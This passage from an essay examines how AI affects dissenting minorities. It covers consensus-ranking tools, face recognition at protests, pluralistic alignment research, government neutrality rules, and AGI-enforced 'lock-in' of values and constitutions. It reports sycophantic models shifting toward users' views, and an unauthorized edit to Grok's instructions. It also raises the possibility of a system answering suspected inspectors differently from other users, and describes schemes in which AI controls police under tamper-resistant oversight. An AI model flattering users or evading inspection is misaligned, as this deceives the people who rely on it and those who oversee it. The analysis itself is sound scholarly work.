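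Suppose 80% of one group and 70% of another want farms to publish how many animals die before slaughter. Multiplying these shares gives the proposal a score of 0.56. If 6% and 3% want to end animal farming altogether, that proposal scores 0.0018. A minister who read only the top of a list ranked by score would never see it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a related method that ranks statements by their approval in the least enthusiastic group. This method would also put the proposal to end animal farming near the bottom, with 3%.

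Such scores can also protect a minority that is large enough for the software to identify as a group. If 90% of the majority wanted to close a sect's schools and 2% of the sect agreed, the score would be only 0.018 (0.90 × 0.02). But in a consultation with 2,000 participants, a minority of 1% is 20 people. The software would probably place them in a larger group, where their opposition would barely affect the result.

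Looking for agreement therefore does more to stop a majority from imposing on a sizeable group than to help a tiny group persuade everyone else. Abolition would have scored badly in 1787 if slave traders had formed one of the groups. Polis does let participants see how their opinions divide, so rare views aren't lost altogether. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for methods that represent different perspectives without merging them into a false consensus. A simple step would be to publish a second list beside the first, with the proposals that a few people strongly supported and their reasons. Officials would have to answer some of these proposals as well.

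### What the law says about protest

A march is harder to fake than a letter, because people have to turn up. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly. In General Comment 37 (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said that governments may restrict a protest only under a clear law, for a legitimate reason such as public safety, and no more than necessary. It also said that governments should generally let protesters gather within sight and sound of the people they want to reach, that violence by a few individuals doesn't make a whole protest violent, and that the police should protect marchers from hostile crowds.

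The committee also said that governments may not use "public morals" to ban a gathering because they oppose what it expresses about sexual orientation or gender identity. It added that people keep some right to privacy in public, that face recognition can violate that right, and that protesters should normally be free to cover their faces. Courts take the committee's interpretations seriously, but it cannot enforce them.

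Face recognition threatens protest because it can turn a photograph of a crowd into a list of names. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) notes that authorities around the world have used it to track and arrest protesters, which discourages others from joining. The rules vary a good deal:

- **European Union.** Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from identifying people live in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act treats searches of recorded footage more leniently, though it forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on such high-risk systems.
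- **Britain.** Police rely on general powers, together with data-protection and human-rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, which had used live cameras at several events, including a protest outside an arms fair. The court objected that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It didn't ban the technology, and the government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025. Police can already order people to remove masks in certain areas.
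- **United States.** No general federal law governs police use of face recognition. Some states limit it, and cities such as San Francisco forbid their own police to use it. Elsewhere, protesters depend mainly on constitutional rights that they may have to assert in court after an arrest.

The European distinction between identifying people from live images and from recorded ones does little to reassure protesters, because being identified a week later is almost as frightening as being identified on the spot.

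### Budapest Pride

Hungary tested these protections in March 2025, when its parliament banned gatherings that broke an earlier law against showing or promoting homosexuality to children. The ban targeted Budapest's annual Pride march. Attendees risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and organizers risked a year in prison. The law also let police use facial recognition to identify attendees. In April, a constitutional amendment placed children's right to moral development above almost every other right.

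The government had ratified the covenant that General Comment 37 interprets, but it went ahead anyway. Civil-liberties groups argued that using face recognition for such a minor offence also broke the AI Act. Whether it did depended partly on when the police searched their pictures, live or afterwards.

The police banned the 2025 Budapest Pride march, but the city's opposition mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event, which he said needed no permission. Well over 100,000 people attended on 28 June, several times the previous record. The police later announced that they wouldn't punish participants, but prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026. Three months later voters removed Viktor Orbán's government, and the dispute over the march was one small reason among many.

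The crowd's size protected it by showing other Hungarians how many people objected and by making the law impractical to enforce. If each fine had taken an official one hour, 100,000 fines would have taken about 60 years of full-time work. An automated system could match the faces, check the addresses and send the fines overnight, so a future crowd couldn't count on being too large to fine.

The marchers also had a mayor with his own office and voters, European institutions watching, and an election ten months away. A lone group of 200 people in a provincial town would have had the same rights on paper but would have fared much worse.

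### What happened when Chinese police bought face recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied China, which lacks those advantages. It compared news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that local police bought more face-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

It is hard to tell whether such purchases reduced protest, because police might have bought cameras just as anger was fading anyway. The researchers therefore used the weather, since people protest more on fine days and police can't control the weather. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

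The companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a police contract, they produced about 49% more software than before, including products for commercial customers. Police spending in response to unrest thus helped fund better tools for controlling it. The study can't show whether people had stopped being angry or had just stayed at home, and news reports miss many small protests. It also covers technology that is now at least seven years old. Today's systems can search footage more cheaply and combine it with messages and travel records.

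### Information without leverage

On the enforcement test, petition and protest are supposed to raise C (lost cooperation) and p (the chance of retaliation). The fully automated ruler in the earlier example needs nobody's cooperation, so C stays at 0. Even if a huge protest raised p from 0.4 to 0.6, the ruler would expect to lose 7 and gain 8 by silencing dissenters, and so would still go ahead. Before automation, the same ruler would have expected to lose 13.

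A ruler can also learn from public complaints while suppressing the pressure they create. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that censors of Chinese social media often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Criticism can help a central government identify corrupt local officials, while collective action can threaten the government itself.

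Petitions may therefore survive in a society where power is concentrated, and some might do good. A ruler who didn't know that a policy was cruel could read about it and stop. But the ruler could learn most of this without petitions, from AI that monitors what people write and buy, and could shut petitions out as easily as the House shut out antislavery petitions in 1836. It took Adams eight years to get the House to reverse this, and he needed colleagues who faced voters to change their minds. If a ruler had no elections or anything else to fear, petitioners would depend on the ruler's willingness to keep reading.

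## What would a pluralism requirement on AI demand?

People who would never read a minority's petition may still ask an AI system what is right. If the system never mentions the minority's argument, those people may not hear it, even though no one has banned it. A law could require AI to serve people with many different moral views, an aim that researchers call pluralistic alignment. It might regulate what a model says, how many independent models people can use, or who decides how the models behave. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a single government-run model could describe every moral view fairly for years, then stop doing so because an official rewrote its instructions.

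### A view that 3% of people hold

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Suppose 3% of a country's adults think it is always wrong to put people in prison, and someone asks a chatbot whether they are right.

An "Overton pluralistic" model sets out every reasonable answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, even if inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it. Designers could survey the public and set a minimum level of support. With a 2% minimum, the model would present the case against prison beside the majority's view, but with a 5% minimum, it would include that case only if there were some evidence for it.

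The definitions create a worse problem for the minority. Sorensen and colleagues treat an answer as correct, and not merely reasonable, if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. If 97% counts as overwhelming, the model could present the morality of prison as settled. By the same standard, a survey of Britain in 1750 might have made approval of the slave trade the correct answer, unless it had included enslaved people.

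A "steerable" model answers from whatever perspective the user requests. Opponents of prison could use one to draft pamphlets that express their views accurately, but other people would see the argument only if they asked for it. Designers also have to decide which perspectives to allow. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce a group to a stereotype.

A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as the population does, so if 3% of people opposed prison, it would oppose prison in 3 conversations out of 100. Someone who asked ten times would have about a 26% chance of hearing that view at least once. This suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it is a poor way to advise a person who asks once.

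| Form of pluralism | What most people who ask once would hear | What the minority depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Both views, if the minority's counts as reasonable | The threshold and the people who set it |
| Steerable | The default answer, unless they request another | Permission to select its perspective |
| Distributional | The majority's view | Its share of the chosen population |

The choice of population matters too, because it changes how large a minority is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers can measure success against everyone's judgments, those of one country or region, or those of a smaller group. For example, opponents of prison might be 3% of the country and half of one church.

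A model could pass such tests across the whole population and still tell each person what they want to hear. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that apparent diversity may come from a chatbot agreeing with each user. It might tell an opponent of prison that prison is wrong and a supporter that it is fine, without explaining to either why the other disagrees. They want a model to acknowledge that its view is one of several, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a reason. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view without giving good reasons. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone does little to help a minority persuade its opponents.

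### How training averages people out

Developers commonly train a model by having people compare pairs of answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers adjust the main model so that its answers score well with the reward model. If 97 out of 100 raters prefer a defence of prisons, the defence scores best every time, and the view of the other three can be missing from all of the main model's answers.

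*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that averaging people's preferences in RLHF consistently served minority groups worse. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) had 20 participants in Malaysia judge responses to 107 prompts, with three people assigned to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response, so choosing a single winner would have discarded answers that most of the judges found acceptable. The exact figure is uncertain because a majority was only two people.

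Researchers have proposed many alternatives to averaging, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reported in June 2026 that nobody had yet applied any of them to a widely available model. It adds that there is a limit to how pluralistic a single finished model can be, which is one reason to want several.

### Do different models give different answers?

Having several models would help most if they differed from one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor about time. They then compared numerical representations of the responses' meaning, scoring identical ones as 1. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

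Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be, and rewording the request reliably produced more variety.

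Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each, and counted exact matches. The models named "oak" 95% of the time. When he asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. The heavily trained assistants from the largest companies conformed most.

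Parikh's result for trees may not carry over to morals, and answers were least concentrated in the "virtue" category, where the most common one, honesty, made up only 23%. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested moral choices more directly, with multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 dilemmas that people had posted online. Each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value.

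The models' value profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Correlations between pairs of the 47 American participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The comparison exaggerates the contrast because each person answered about 110 questions while most models answered thousands, so chance alone would make the human profiles vary more. Two models could also disagree on many dilemmas and still choose each value equally often overall.

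The models' average profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of the human participants. That might satisfy a company that wants to please most of its customers, but it is less helpful to dissenters, who already hear the average opinion from other people. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in different languages and found a similar pattern, with nearly all the models varying less between languages than people did.

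A law that counts suppliers is a poor measure of pluralism if their models tend to omit the same arguments. Suppose five suppliers each offer a model with a 20% chance of omitting an important argument. If the omissions were independent, all five models would omit it only about 0.03% of the time. If the models behaved identically, all five would omit it 20% of the time, and the four extra suppliers would add nothing.

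### A jury made of software

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system that would keep people's different judgments separate and update them as values change. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded at once and given their machines the moral views of the day. People would now be living with those views. Her system has three stages:

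1. Many people compare pairs of answers. From their choices, the system learns a few scales on which judgments differ, and it gives each person a weight on each scale. The scales and weights together form a small software model of that person.
2. When a question arrives, the AI drafts a varied set of answers. A jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. From time to time, new people answer a short list of questions. The system works out their weights on the existing scales and adds them to the pool of jurors. Old jurors can retire after a fixed period.

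The third stage needs little data from each person because the system doesn't have to learn the scales again. Freedman cites earlier research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate one person's weights. If jurors served for eleven years, with equal numbers joining each year, the average juror's views would be five years old.

She tested the idea with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, using six scales from moral psychology. The typical sixteenth-century traditionalist had weights of −1.0 for equality and 1.2 for authority. One answer about women's rights opposed equal rights on the grounds that heaven had set men over women. It scored −2 on equality and 2 on authority, so those two scales contributed (−1.0 × −2) + (1.2 × 2), or 4.4 points. The other four scales brought the traditionalist's total to 7.2, compared with −3.6 for the typical modern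 progressive.

Simulated sixteenth-century juries of 30 chose that answer in all 200 random draws under each of Freedman's four voting rules. Reformists made up a quarter of that century's simulated population but never changed the result. They were also fairly mild, since Freedman's weights imply that the typical reformist would still have given the answer a positive score of 3.4.

When the jurors came from all three centuries, the outcome depended on the voting rule. Under the two rules that rely on first choices, the same answer about heaven usually won. Under the two that use full rankings, the winner was usually an answer saying that women had earned the vote through wartime work and should get it in orderly steps. One of these two, the Borda count, gives an answer points for its place in each ranking. Other researchers have shown that ordinary preference training amounts to a Borda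 count, so developers who train this way are already using a voting rule, even if they have never discussed one.

The simulation is crude. Under all four rules, the twentieth-century jury usually chose an answer calling on magistrates to root out witchcraft, which few real people of that century would have supported. Freedman presents the experiment as an illustration and acknowledges that the choice of jurors, questions and voting rule affects whose values count. She warns that a system might look democratic while producing unrepresentative results.

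A random jury of 30 would include no opponents of prison 40% of the time, and a lone opponent would rarely win a vote. The system might also miss a new kind of moral concern entirely. For example, if nobody's judgments had varied with the interests of digital minds when the system learned its scales, a later juror who cared about those interests could express that concern only through scales for other things. The system is designed to follow changes in public opinion, so a minority would still have to change that opinion by other means.

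### Writing the disagreement down

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, objects that problems start before anyone votes, when designers decide what people may vote on. In one of his cases, community groups helped train an AI that makes images of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between images and used majority votes to turn them into simple preferences. People preferred the retrained model's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons came out neutral. A neutral answer could mean that the two images were equally good, that a picture couldn't show what mattered, or that people disagreed, and the training target couldn't preserve these differences.

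Mushkani accepts that public bodies have to reach decisions. He wants them to treat each decision as provisional, publish how they combined people's judgments, record the dissent and say what would make them reconsider. He also wants affected people to be able to challenge the categories, not just the results. He distinguishes consultation, which lets them speak, from a right to an answer and from a right to halt a release until a review is complete.

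Courts have long kept records of this kind. Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only dissenter when the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in 1896. Lawyers could still read his reasons when the court turned against segregation in 1954. A pluralistic AI could likewise show the majority's answer with a short minority report, giving the opponents of prison a few sentences in their own words. This would take little effort, but it might make answers tiresome to read. Mushkani also has no evidence yet that his procedures improve decisions.

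### More suppliers, public models and reserved seats

Lehrer (2025) argues in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* for the greatest possible diversity of models. He opposes a compulsory moral code for all AI and the favouring of "national champions", and he wants strong open-source alternatives. He argues that if every system shared the same assumptions, one mistake could spread through all of them. He would still hold AI that practises medicine or law to the ethics of those professions. His examples of diversity include Magisterium AI, which answers from Catholic teaching, and Rebbe.io, which draws on rabbinic sources. Small groups can already have models that take their beliefs seriously, though these mostly reach people who share the beliefs or are curious about them.

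Governments could promote diversity through what they buy. A school system might have to offer models from at least three developers, let pupils switch between them, and ensure that no developer accounts for more than half of the use. The buyer would need to test whether the models disagreed on moral questions, because they may share training data or be trained on one another's output. Jiang and colleagues suggest both as possible reasons for the similarity they found between models. Mushkani would also require public agencies to show that affected communities had helped to define the problem. These rules would be fairly easy to introduce, but they would cover only public services unless private customers adopted them too.

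A publicly owned model would give citizens an alternative to a few companies' models. Critics could also inspect it if it were as open as the Swiss one. But its public owner may answer to the government in power. In 2016 a new law let Poland's treasury minister appoint and dismiss the heads of the public broadcasters, and the broadcasters soon favoured the governing party. A public model would need a budget and a board that ministers couldn't easily change, and a published copy that others could run if the government took control of the board.

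Minorities could also have a formal say over the instructions that developers give their models. A board of 100 members chosen in proportion to opinion would have three opponents of prison, who would be outvoted whenever the board disagreed about prison. Reserved seats would guarantee that someone spoke for them. A veto would give them real power, but only a few groups could have one. If ten groups each independently blocked one proposed change in ten, only 35% of changes would pass. Reserved seats and vetoes also both require a list of recognized minorities, which would leave out any moral view that nobody held when officials drew it up.

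Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, favour many legitimate centres of oversight, with communities adapting AI to their own ideas of a good life. Their group includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside companies that would have to share control. But these employees' support does not commit their employers, and the companies' owners could overrule them.

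### Ramsahoye's parliament of AI representatives

Ramsahoye, whose grid sorted the futures of competing cultures, also proposes a "moral parliament" of AI agents. Each agent would learn one culture's values, speak for them, settle disputes and help find compromises. The agents might have a form of legal personhood. Ramsahoye suggests the Internet Government, an early-stage project of the Society Library, as a candidate for such an institution. It would represent perspectives instead of people, and replace majority rule with a threshold for deciding which laws address every legitimate concern.

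Counting perspectives rather than people could help the opponents of prison a good deal, because their argument would count as one perspective whether 3% or 30% of people held it. Somebody would still have to decide which perspectives deserved a seat and which concerns were legitimate. Otherwise a campaign could invent a thousand slightly different perspectives to gain a thousand seats.

Cultures also have internal dissenters. An agent trained on a sect's sermons would speak for the sect's elders and not for a girl who wanted to leave. The agents might represent their cultures badly, too. When Huang and colleagues asked several models to pick the action that best matched a given value, the models were right about 89% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models had to act as a person who held the value, by up to 6.6 percentage points for one value. Better models would probably make fewer mistakes,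 but agents built on the same model could still share its blind spots.

A software representative is also easy to alter. Whoever runs the parliament's computers could make an agent slightly more agreeable before each vote, and the people it represented might never notice. Human delegates, by contrast, can refuse an order, resign or tell a newspaper what happened. To guard against tampering, each culture would have to run its agent on its own machines and be able to withdraw it.

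### When the government defines neutrality

A government that requires AI to be fair has to say what fairness means. President Donald Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" allows federal agencies to buy only language models that pursue the truth and are ideologically neutral. It was partly a response to a real failure, when Google's image generator changed the race of historical figures. The order permits partisan judgments that a user asks for, so a federal employee could still request the case against prison. Companies can meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions they give the model.

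But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, lists ideas such as systemic racism under it, and includes none from the other side. A later president could keep the word "neutral" and change the examples. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the requirements into their contracts and update their buying rules by March 2026. It asked mainly for documents from suppliers and a way for users to report biased answers. That burden is fairly light, but a company that fails to comply can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing its model. Because making a separate version for one customer is expensive, a company might apply the government's preferences to all its customers.

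China's 2023 rules for AI services offered to the general public require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Companies must register these services with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for one test bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second test prevents companies from making their models refuse every political question, so officials influence what a model says as well as what it leaves out.

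The American and Chinese systems differ greatly. An American who dislikes the government's idea of neutrality can use a model the government doesn't buy, and the Constitution limits what officials can demand of private speech. Chinese companies can't lawfully offer the public a chatbot that calls for an end to one-party rule. But both governments have claimed the right to define acceptable answers for the models they regulate.

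Neutrality can also conflict with pluralism. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins high approval from people on opposing sides of an issue, and notes that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval. If supporters of harsher and milder prison sentences both disliked answers that included the view that all prisons are wrong, a developer could raise its neutrality score by leaving that view out. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on neutrality. A law requiring neutrality could therefore leave small minorities worse off than having no law.

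### Who puts a view out of bounds?

At present the developer usually sets an AI's limits, by writing the model's instructions and choosing the people who rate its answers. Governments add their own. Some limits are necessary, since no minority has a right to an AI that helps it poison a reservoir. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should settle a non-negotiable floor first and represent diverse values only above it, even though this would rule out many things that people want. The danger is that a floor set too high could exclude legitimate dissent in the name of safety. The northern Democrats who backed the gag rule on antislavery petitions might well have defended it that way.

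Lehrer says that the law should regulate what AI systems do, not what they appear to think. Under such a law, a model could refuse to help with a prison break and still explain why some people want to abolish prisons. Mushkani proposes that in hard cases, whoever excludes a claim must name it, give reasons, say who decided and allow an appeal. Prison abolitionists whose claims were excluded would then at least know that this had happened and whose decision to challenge.

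A better rule for inclusion could admit any view that identifiable people sincerely hold and can give reasons for, without requiring a fixed level of public support. It could also have the model state how common each view is, so that users don't mistake a view held by 3% of the country for one held by half. Even long answers would have to leave some views out, and a developer could make that selection partly by lot.

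### One edited instruction

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed its instructions without permission. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so odd, but they would have found it much harder to notice if Grok had started leaving out an argument.

Outsiders can look for such changes by asking many models the same questions every week, much as Parikh did with trees and tools. A court, a regulator or a large customer could then penalize a developer that had broken its promises. This works as long as those bodies are independent of the developer and of the government. A developer that wanted to cheat might also give different answers to users it suspected of being inspectors.

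Under the enforcement test, pluralism requirements are meant to raise D, the direct cost of repression, and p, the chance of retaliation. The fully automated ruler in the earlier example gains 8 by silencing dissenters and expects to lose 5. If developers in several countries kept presenting the dissenters' arguments, and this raised D from 1 to 3 and p from 0.4 to 0.6, the ruler would expect to lose 9 and would leave the dissenters alone.

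If everyone used one model and the ruler controlled it, the same requirement could do harm. The ruler could remove an argument by editing one instruction, so D might fall to 0.1. People who never heard the argument wouldn't defend those who made it, so p might fall to 0.2. The ruler would then expect to lose only 2.1. Dissenters would be safer with five mediocre models under separate control than with one very fair model that their ruler could change overnight.

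## Can protections for dissent last without freezing today's morality?

If a ruler can remove a minority's argument by editing one instruction, dissenters have good reason to want protections that nobody can edit. But people have also tried to make injustice permanent. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making this irrevocable. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified the amendment, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead.

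In 1836, the House of Representatives needed only an ordinary majority to impose the gag rule on antislavery petitions. A protection that a majority can repeal so easily does little for an unpopular minority, but one that nobody can repeal imposes the moral views of the people who wrote it on everyone who lives later. In the past, nobody could make a law permanent because every law relied on people who would eventually die, change their minds or lose a war, but AI might remove that limit.

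### How AI could make values permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years. It does not claim that anyone will do this. The essay takes AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

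The institution would first have to store its values exactly. Writing records too little for this, since we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. But an AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders, and the institution could then store the whole AI. Computers can correct random damage by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of a particular error between checks, a majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. If the copies were kept on different continents, a local disaster would not destroy them all.

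The institution would then have to act on those values through AI systems that kept learning about the world, and this learning might gradually change the systems' own values. To guard against this, the institution could load a fresh copy of the original AI for each hard case and ask for its judgment. Several copies could review the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Other copies could test the working systems in simulated crises and reset them often. If an argument repeatedly unsettled the copies acting as judges, the institution could withhold it from them, or even stop philosophical inquiry altogether.

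Finally, the institution would have to prevent outsiders and rebels from disrupting it. Regimes have fallen to foreign armies, new technologies, succession struggles and coups. A worldwide institution that relied on loyal AI would have no foreign enemies and no human soldiers to join a coup. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a full-time AI watcher for each person would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year by 2032.

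Forethought is least sure about keeping the AI systems loyal, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI the intended values. But a dominant institution could ban competing systems and take as long as it needed to solve this problem. The argument about disruption also assumes that most of the world's powers have already agreed to set up such an institution, or that it has become dominant some other way.

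Such an institution might not censor dissenters. If AI did all its essential work, the public couldn't threaten it, so it would have little reason to care what people said. Dissenters might speak freely for a million years without changing anything.

### Could the same methods keep a society open?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that its founders approved, such as change through voting or moral reflection. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill similarly writes that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should try to make the locked-in values open-minded and exploratory. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes this passage and criticizes him for paying too little attention to conscience.

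In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make AI uphold a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. It builds all police and military AI to obey the constitution and to consult this AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

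He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Suppose an AI enforced a constitutional rule that anyone may argue peacefully against any law, including this one, and that nobody may punish them or cut off their income for it. Dissenters would have an enforcer that never died and had no career to protect. Whether they could rely on it would depend on who wrote the rule, who could correct a misreading, and who controlled the AI.

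Even people who write generous protections for dissent have blind spots. England's Toleration Act of 1689 let Quakers worship freely but excluded Catholics and anyone who denied the Trinity. If an AI had enforced the Act as written ever since, it would still be excluding them. Protections written today might leave out digital minds, or a kind of dissenter nobody has thought of yet.

AI companies already write documents they call constitutions. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution for its Claude models and can rewrite it at will. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose religious tolerance did not bind his successors. It proposes an outside board of five to seven members that could delay any release by 90 days, though the company would still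 write the constitution.

Misreadings would be harder to correct than damaged files, because copies of an AI share its misunderstandings. If there were a 10% chance that the original AI had misunderstood the word "peacefully", a vote among five copies would also have a 10% chance of being wrong. Reloading the original would only repeat the mistake. Consulting a founder could also slow moral change. Madison owned slaves, and American courts might have taken even longer to turn against segregation if they had been able to ask him what the Constitution meant.

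The tests for drift could also flag moral progress as a fault. *AGI and Lock-in* treats it as a warning sign when a better-informed AI endorses something that a less-informed version of itself strongly rejects. A person persuaded by a good argument shows the same sign. The Quakers who agreed to expel slave traders in 1774 might well have failed such a test if Quakers from 1700 had judged them.

Somebody outside the system therefore has to be able to overrule it. If an ordinary majority could do so, an unpopular minority would again depend on the majority's tolerance. One compromise would be to make the protection easier to widen than to narrow. A simple majority could extend it to a new group, while narrowing it would take a two-thirds majority in two votes held ten years apart. Some cases wouldn't fit this scheme. For example, a ruling that lets protesters shout outside a clinic gives them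 more freedom but leaves the patients less protected.

Control of the enforcer matters most. The fully automated ruler in the earlier example gains 8 by silencing dissenters, loses 1 directly and would lose another 10 if others retaliated. If an independent AI commanded the police and had a 95% chance of turning them against a ruler who broke the rule, the ruler's expected loss would be 10.5, which is more than the gain, so the ruler would leave the dissenters alone. But if the ruler could retrain the AI, the threat would vanish and the ruler would command the police too. If nobody could retrain it, its mistakes would be permanent. The authority that guarantees exit poses the same problem.

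A middle course would require, say, four of five independent custodians to approve any change to the enforcer. MacAskill also describes treaties between countries that AI could enforce, with each side checking that the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty. Such treaties would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, and at least two countries strong enough to bargain.

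### What Germany put beyond amendment

People have long tried to make constitutions hard to change, usually by requiring a supermajority to amend them. In a chamber of 100 members, a two-thirds rule allows any 34 to block the repeal of a protection. A moral minority with three seats would still need 31 allies who disliked its views but valued the protection. Any 34 members could also block a reform, as slaveholding states in the United States hoped to do.

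A supermajority requirement can fail, as Germany's did in March 1933. The German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent. The vote met the two-thirds requirement, but only after the authorities had kept the Communist members out, many of them in custody, and stormtroopers had surrounded the rest.

In response, the 1949 German constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment affecting certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the federal system. The clause does not list the articles on free speech and assembly, although the principles it protects cover part of what those articles guarantee. It binds parliament but does not bind Germans forever, because under another article the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

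Judges still have to decide what the clause forbids. In 1970, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld an amendment on phone tapping. The amendment let the authorities tap people's phones without telling them, and it replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. Three of the eight judges thought that the unamendable principles forbade the amendment.

Rigid constitutions may also fail sooner. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tracked 792 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. By the end of that period, countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The researchers estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. The researchers' explanation is that an ambitious leader who runs into a limit can amend the text, reinterpret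 it or throw it out, and is more likely to throw it out if it is hard to change.

But a long-lived constitution doesn't necessarily protect anyone. A leader who can easily amend a constitution has less need to replace it, but may use amendments to remove its protections. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian while it wrote them. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution outlasted his dictatorship, though with large amendments.

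Frequent replacement has also limited the damage that bad constitutions can do. A country whose constitution entrenched a moral mistake had a fair chance of replacing that constitution within a generation. AI enforcement would protect good constitutions from being replaced, but it would also remove the chance to replace bad ones.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

An expiry clause makes a law lapse unless someone renews it. In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He held that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no more right to bind the next than one nation has to bind another.

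He took the number from a French table of 23,994 deaths. In a population with the table's birth and death rates, half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have consented to a law would be gone. Coincidentally, 19 years is also the median lifespan of constitutions, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*.

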